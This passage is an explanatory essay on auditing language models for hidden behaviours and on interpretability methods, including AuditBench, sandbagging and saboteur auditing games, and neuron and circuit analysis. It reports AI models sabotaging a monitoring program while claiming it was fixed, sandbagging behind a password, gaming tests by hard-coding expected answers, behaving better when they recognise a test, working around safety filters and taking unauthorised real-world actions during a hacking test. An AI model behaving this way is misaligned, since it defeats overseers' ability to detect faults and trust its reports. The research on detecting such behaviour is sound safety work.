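Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. With text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested two versions of each tool, one in which the agent wrote its own prompts and one in which a second model generated a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers.

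| Added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, batch of prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch of prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch of prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a fixed pattern to the target's activations, here one meant to make its answers more honest. It was one of five tools that used the network's internals. Another was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often name. A third, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

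These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with mild concealment. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with mild concealment, and they lowered the rate by three to four points on models with strong concealment. Conversation-trained models with strong concealment were the hardest targets. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

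In 2025, Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the earlier game by Marks and colleagues. This may be compatible with the AuditBench results, because that game inspired the document method, and the AuditBench models on which interpretability tools helped were the document-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models were all trained the same way could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

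### Useful evidence that agents don't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents neglect good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the target begin its reply with words it would probably have said anyway. Generating prompts automatically helped because the agent no longer had to write them itself.

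Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those.

The agents may also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this cheating. In another case, summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

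Mechanical Phish had a similar gap between the crashes it found and the flaws it could prove, partly because of bugs in its own code. Some of the auditing agents' failures come from poor judgement, so their gap may narrow as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less to more capable agents.

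### Suspicion as a pointer

An auditor's suspicion can narrow a search, much as the code changes did in the AI Cyber Challenge's delta scans. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with mild concealment. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. The autoencoder brought up features about AI governance and regulation, which pointed the agent to the right subject to ask about, though they didn't demonstrate the behaviour itself. With activation oracles, the agent succeeded in 14 runs.

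User sampling helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and compared the answers with those given to people from other AI companies. It found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

A suspicion can point an auditor to the wrong thing, unlike a list of changed lines. Anthropic's Petri simulates situations, runs the target model in them and picks out the most interesting conversations. Its standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with most of AuditBench's behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to pursue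 ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

Auditors can get something closer to a delta scan if they have the model from before its last stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after such training. It identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But someone still has to interpret the difference between the models, because training can slightly alter a very large number of parameters, whereas a change to a program is a readable list of edited lines.

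### Judging without a crash

The counterpart of a proof of vulnerability is a prompt that makes the model show the planted behaviour, but it is weaker evidence. A crash on one input is enough to show that a program has a flaw, whereas one flattering reply may just be politeness, which an ordinary model would sometimes show too.

To confirm that they had planted a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model 50 situations designed to bring it out. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the share of answers scoring at least 5 with the share for the original Llama model. Saying that a model has the behaviour therefore means that it shows the behaviour more often than a normal model would. A single answer can't establish this, and the language model may score some answers wrongly.

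Some behaviour is easier to judge. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. They asked one of these models to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour. The model removed the patterns the program searched for and reported that the program was fixed. Anyone who reads the edit can see what the model did. A language model asked to look for clear sabotage like this found none in the two harmless comparison models. When it looked for subtle flaws that could be sabotage, it also flagged some of the harmless models' answers, since an honest mistake can look the same.

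In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to sandbag, which means to hide an ability during a test. The models were trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it, and the difference was statistically significant. Anyone with the password can repeat this automatic check, much as anyone can rerun a proof of vulnerability, but the auditors didn't have the password.

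### False alarms

Taylor and colleagues' auditors did badly. They had to classify five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the organisers had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

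The fake overflow that one team added to its programs in 2016 misled rivals in a similar way, but the referee gave no points for suspicion alone. In an auditing game, a mistaken suspicion may look as convincing as a correct one. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had a probe, a simple detector trained on the network's activations, that correctly flagged deception in one sandbagger. But it also gave false alarms for harmless models that behaved oddly, so the auditors found it hard to trust.

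AuditBench can't show how common such errors are, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. An agent that finds the behaviour may also have made nine wrong guesses.

Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Likewise, many machines in the 2016 hacking competition protected programs without determining whether the programs contained a flaw or where it was.

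### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short, narrow course of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes only a small and fairly readable part of the network. A tendency that emerged gradually throughout training could be more spread out and harder to find, in which case success rates on planted behaviours would overstate how well auditors find such tendencies.

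The bias could also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might write down its plan, which would make it easier to catch. But it might also adapt when auditors tried to bring out its full abilities, which a password-locked model does not do. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities and don't claim to know which is more likely.

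Researchers who use planted behaviours reply that nothing else lets them measure what an audit misses. Anthropic makes this argument but admits that the behaviours may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues try to reduce this problem by planting each behaviour in four ways, so that a tool has to work on more than one kind of model. This is a good reason to use AuditBench to compare tools, but a weaker reason to expect the same success rates on natural behaviours, since all four methods involve deliberate training.

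Auditors have found some behaviours that nobody planted, just as the machines in the AI Cyber Challenge found real vulnerabilities. For example, Anthropic's third agent found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. The share of such behaviours that auditors find is unknown.

Other natural behaviour was found outside these audits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute measured how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the simulation and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

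People can search much more thoroughly once they know what kind of incident to look for. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records for signs such as web addresses and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This kind of search is closer to having an oracle, because contact with an outside system leaves a trace that a simple program can detect.

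### Audits of new models in late 2026

Anthropic now uses auditing agents whenever it assesses a major new model. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, included an automated behavioural audit, tests of the network's internals and reports from outside testers. The investigation produced tens of thousands of test conversations, and experts read hundreds of them. The audit found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that the November assessment of Mythos 5.2 also included an automated audit.

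The results contribute to broader safety judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the alignment assessment as one of four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive fault that nobody has noticed. One limitation the report lists is that faults that appear only in particular situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

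Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of such an audit on five models, three of which were saboteurs that had not been trained to evade an audit. The agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model, based on about 700 scenarios. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

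The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two saboteurs, and it nearly always noted this in its summaries of the individual conversations. The evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of summaries, because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often in minor ways. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. If the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that a subtler saboteur, or one that recognised it was being audited, might have escaped detection.

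### What a clean audit shows

When auditors miss a planted behaviour, the organisers learn that this combination of auditor, tools and time was inadequate for that model. If auditors find nothing in a new model, the audit alone can't show whether the behaviour is absent or they missed it.

It does count as some evidence. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour. The auditors use a method that finds such behaviours 58 per cent of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and for simplicity it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to:

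```
0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%
```

If the method finds 22 per cent of such behaviours, as the average setup did on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. Both results depend on the natural behaviour being about as hard to find as the planted ones.

Audits can also miss rare behaviours. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of 2,100 conversations has a 19 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing situations likely to trigger the behaviour, but only if they already suspect it. Anthropic says that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well,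 and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. It also says that its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, an agent with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the conversations scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it thought it was being tested, the audit would make it look safer than it is.

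## Automated attempts to explain a whole network

When auditors find no hidden behaviour in a model, there may be none, or they may have missed it. Some interpretability researchers hope to settle such questions by listing everything a network represents. If a complete list contains no feature for deceiving users, for instance, the network has no such feature. This aim, known as enumerative safety, has been one of the main reasons given since 2022 for exhaustive interpretability, the attempt to explain every component or computation of a network.

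The conclusion that no component of a network represents anything dangerous has the same logical form as the claim that a program has no flaws. Checking 99 per cent of the components doesn't prove it. A network has a fixed number of components, so a machine could in principle check them all, but it can't check every possible input.

Examining neurons one at a time is not enough, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. One feature might raise neurons 4 and 9 together, while another raises neuron 4 and lowers neuron 9, so someone who examines the two neurons separately will find neither feature.

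Even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't show how the model uses them. A model that can write a crime novel has to represent deception, so finding a feature for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the feature plays no part in the computations that determine what the model tells its users, which requires knowing how the components work together.

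### A label for every neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The method had three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text marked with how strongly the neuron responded to each word, and writes a short label, such as "days of the week".
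2. GPT-4 sees only the label and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real responses. This is the label's score, and 1 is perfect.

The process needs no human judgement, so it can run on any number of neurons. But OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models.

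*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then checked the best labels. About 1,700 labels, covering 0.6 per cent of all neurons, scored at least 0.8, and the paper tested a random sample of 300. When a label implied that its neuron would respond to a phrase, the neuron did so 64 per cent of the time. Only half of the phrases that the neurons did respond to fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

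The high scores were possible because the scoring used only ten pieces of text, five that the neuron responded to most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent, so the wrong label will almost certainly get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this by writing test sentences based on the label.

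Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the neurons as their labels suggested. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, replacing its activation with the value it has for a different year should change the answer. They found little or no effect. OpenAI had already acknowledged that a label describes only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the network predict a capital letter or count sentences, and its label would be the same either way.

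### From neurons to features

To deal with superposition, researchers moved from neurons to features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time:

```
activations = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + remainder
```

Each d is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present for the current input. Training pushes most of the f's to zero. A language model can then label the patterns much as GPT-4 labelled neurons.

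Labelling a network's features is now cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found the labels similar to those that people write. Still, the *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, notes that not every feature corresponds to something people can interpret or act on.

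The remainder is a more serious problem for enumerative safety. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe it as significant, with no sign of going away. A larger sparse autoencoder picks up concepts that a smaller one left in the remainder. The remainder therefore contains real features as well as noise, and one of those features could be dangerous. The list of features is incomplete, just as a fuzzer's coverage is incomplete while it keeps reaching new code.

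Sparse autoencoders also show what a network represents at one point, but not how it computed that representation or what it does next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to fill this gap by linking features into circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out one task. One method needed circuits with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Another, from Anthropic, works on commercial models and gives much clearer results, but it analyses only one prompt at a time, which is like tracing one path through a program. It also can't fully explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on.

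### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to read from the start. In an ordinary, dense network, almost every neuron is connected to everything in the neighbouring layers. The researchers trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights (the strengths of the connections) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

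They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the network frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead froze the circuit and left the rest of the network running, the model did the task badly, which showed that the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

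The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked out each one by hand in about a day. One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating which kind. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

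Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold, rather than counting brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two open brackets, so after 10 words or symbols the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. After 20, the average has fallen to 0.1 and the model closes only one.

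The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also caused the opposite error by putting an extra open bracket in a comment before a simple list. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The explanation led directly to inputs that trigger a fault, including in networks that nobody had explained. Driller, by contrast, found crashes without any account of what the program was doing.

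This is one of the most detailed accounts of a language model's workings so far, but it covers only a few of the model's behaviours. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. The parts involved in the bracket circuit have about 1,500 connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without knowing which task to look for. Some parts with a clear meaning in one task also respond to other things outside it.

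*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to an exhaustive approach by trying to explain weights one at a time, independently of any chosen task. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in the dense model used for comparison. It also reports that a large share of all the weights is explained, since a weight of zero needs no explanation. The share of nonzero weights explained is the better measure of progress. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9 per cent of the network counts as explained before any nonzero weight has been explained.

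Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which might reveal patterns that also occur in larger ones. They have also begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In early tests, changing the quotation signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model's activations made the dense model more likely to use the other quotation mark. Doing this for everything a leading model can do would take too much computing, so the team suggests covering only an important subject such as deception, which would be a return to question-driven interpretability.

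### Proofs that measure understanding

Freezing parts of a network tests an explanation on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a test that covers every input. They reasoned that people who understand how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input.

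Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network has a single layer and, based on the dimensions they give, 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of inputs right.

All of them work in roughly the same way. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input contains 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 49. If the next largest number is 40, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as the 40.

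Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation on the network's parameters, together with a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
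| Treat the network as three separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of those paths | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

Running the network on every input requires no understanding of how it works. The strategy in the second row relies on the fact that attention averages over the numbers in the input. If the network is correct on 50, 7, 7, 20 and on 50, 33, 33, 20, along with a few similar inputs, it must also be correct on 50, 7, 33, 20. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which makes it about four million times shorter.

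The shorter proofs rely on the explanation more heavily and guarantee less. The explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If ten small errors could each shift the result by one unit, they will usually cancel to some extent, but the proof has to allow for a shift of ten. In the part of the network that directs attention, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the explanation is nearly exact there. Yet when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind this part separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up.

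Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, while the average network gives about 13,000, and it doesn't identify which inputs fail. The proof of the seL4 kernel, by contrast, covers what happens at every call. The networks are also tiny. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could still run every case for comparison.

The amount by which the bound falls short shows how much of the network's behaviour the explanation fails to capture. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation, whether a person or a machine produced it. It measures the explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

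### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, two researchers drew opposite conclusions from this record. Nanda, in the post from Google DeepMind, announced that his team had given up trying to completely reverse engineer networks. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the goal was still viable.

Nanda's best example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but this was because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders, on which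 the field had spent years, did no better than this method.

The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to shrink the unexplained remainder. It now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody could say what a smaller remainder was good for. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected a detector built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model, and trying the simplest methods first.

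The team's view of networks also supports this choice. It suspects that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main reasons for their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. All the successes so far have come from the clear part. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which muddles the results of experiments. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which adds complexity. The team regards ambitious work as one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop.

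Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. This understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Gao also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones.

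He also points to rapid progress. In 2022, the best-known circuit in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the neurons. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained its models to be readable. He also concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but his next target is a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

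A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense, since nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind. A person could study only the details relevant to a particular question, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing else in the network invalidates it. That again requires an account of the whole network, much as each seL4 invariant required a proof that covered the whole kernel. The commenter added that if researchers accept answers that are well supported but not certain, the ambitious approach becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

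Others worried about what the pragmatic approach would neglect. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by its score on a task, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods produce any understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is partly right but missing something, and agrees with the pragmatists that research has to be tied to actual behaviour and data.

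The case for the pragmatic approach is stronger when people already suspect something specific, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The approach cannot lead to enumerative safety, because a dangerous tendency could lie in the messy part of the network that pragmatic researchers are willing to leave unexplained. Gao's programme could in principle explain that part, but it has not yet done so even for a small model.

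### What each side expects from AI researchers

Both sides expect AI systems to do much of the interpretability work. Among the pragmatists, the Google DeepMind team already counts agents that carry out investigations as one of the field's successes, and considers teaching agents to do interpretability a promising area. The Oxford agenda likewise describes a hypothetical doctor who questions a diagnostic system about its advice and gets an explanation. In each case, as with the auditing agents, the work starts from a question.

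Gao and colleagues expect the circuits behind complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, perhaps too large for people to understand without automated help. They suspect that a lack of good basic units for describing a network is holding back automated research, and that sparse circuits could supply those units. A commenter who supported Gao judged the existing programmes by whether they "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour".

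Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", because every experiment runs on a computer and an agent can test a claim by changing the network. Tan says the difficulty in 2025 had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Tan, built an agent that reviews interpretability research by examining the code and data as well as the written paper. It checks whether the work followed its plan, whether rerunning the experiments gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examine the problem of judging an agent's explanations of the parts of a circuit.

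Such reviews can catch careless or invented results, but an explanation can pass all three of Bai and colleagues' checks and still cover only a small part of the network. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI systems are likely to make progress on interpretability if a machine can verify it, but that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified objective. Agents that are meant to explain a whole network therefore need an automatic score for completeness, like the percentage of matched bytes in a decompilation project.

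### A score for a full explanation

Gao proposes two ways to test an explanation of a network. One replaces the network's real activations with those that a machine predicts from the written explanations, and measures how much worse the network performs. This is a stricter version of the 2023 neuron score, because a label that looks right but leaves out something the network depends on would make the output worse. The other, called causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the difference doesn't matter. If the explanation is right, the output should barely change. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such measures, so researchers use weaker ones.

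A score also has to reward brevity, because a complete copy of the network would predict all its activations perfectly without explaining them. Proofs similarly have to be scored on both accuracy and length. An agent scored only on accuracy would run the network on every input, and one scored only on length would write a short proof that guarantees nothing about the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a measure that includes both. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 in response to the dispute, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without trying it on examples. It then counts the bits of surprise that remain after the explanation. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit,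 and a less likely coincidence adds one bit for each halving of its odds. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select it.

The smallest worked example is a network with 10 parameters that finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. Its behaviour divides into six regions, and in each one the output is a weighted difference of the two inputs. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits to check 10 signs and 4 sizes among the parameters, and 4 bits to check which of two coefficients is larger in four of the regions. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to agree to within one part in 2,048, which takes 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about as much information as training had to supply. The explanation also predicts an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured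 rate.

The method has trouble even with small networks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, though it had to exploit approximate symmetries to get there. It has not fully understood the next one it studied closely, which has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do and used that idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99 per cent accuracy. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design, or derive the 95.3 per cent accuracy from the parameters. Path explosion also rules out going through the regions one by one, because their number grows exponentially with depth.

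ARC has also set an easier challenge for the same network, to estimate its accuracy from its parameters as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computing. It would consider success on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough. An agent could work on the challenge without supervision, since a program can calculate the score. But success might not produce an explanation people can read. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability, because it wants an algorithm that produces the estimates. Such an algorithm could still help with safety if it could estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to show up in tests.

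These methods all require a measure of performance to estimate. A program can check whether a network has picked the second-largest number, and Gross and colleagues' method works for any measure that someone can specify formally. Nobody has yet formally specified how to measure whether a language model is deceiving its users.
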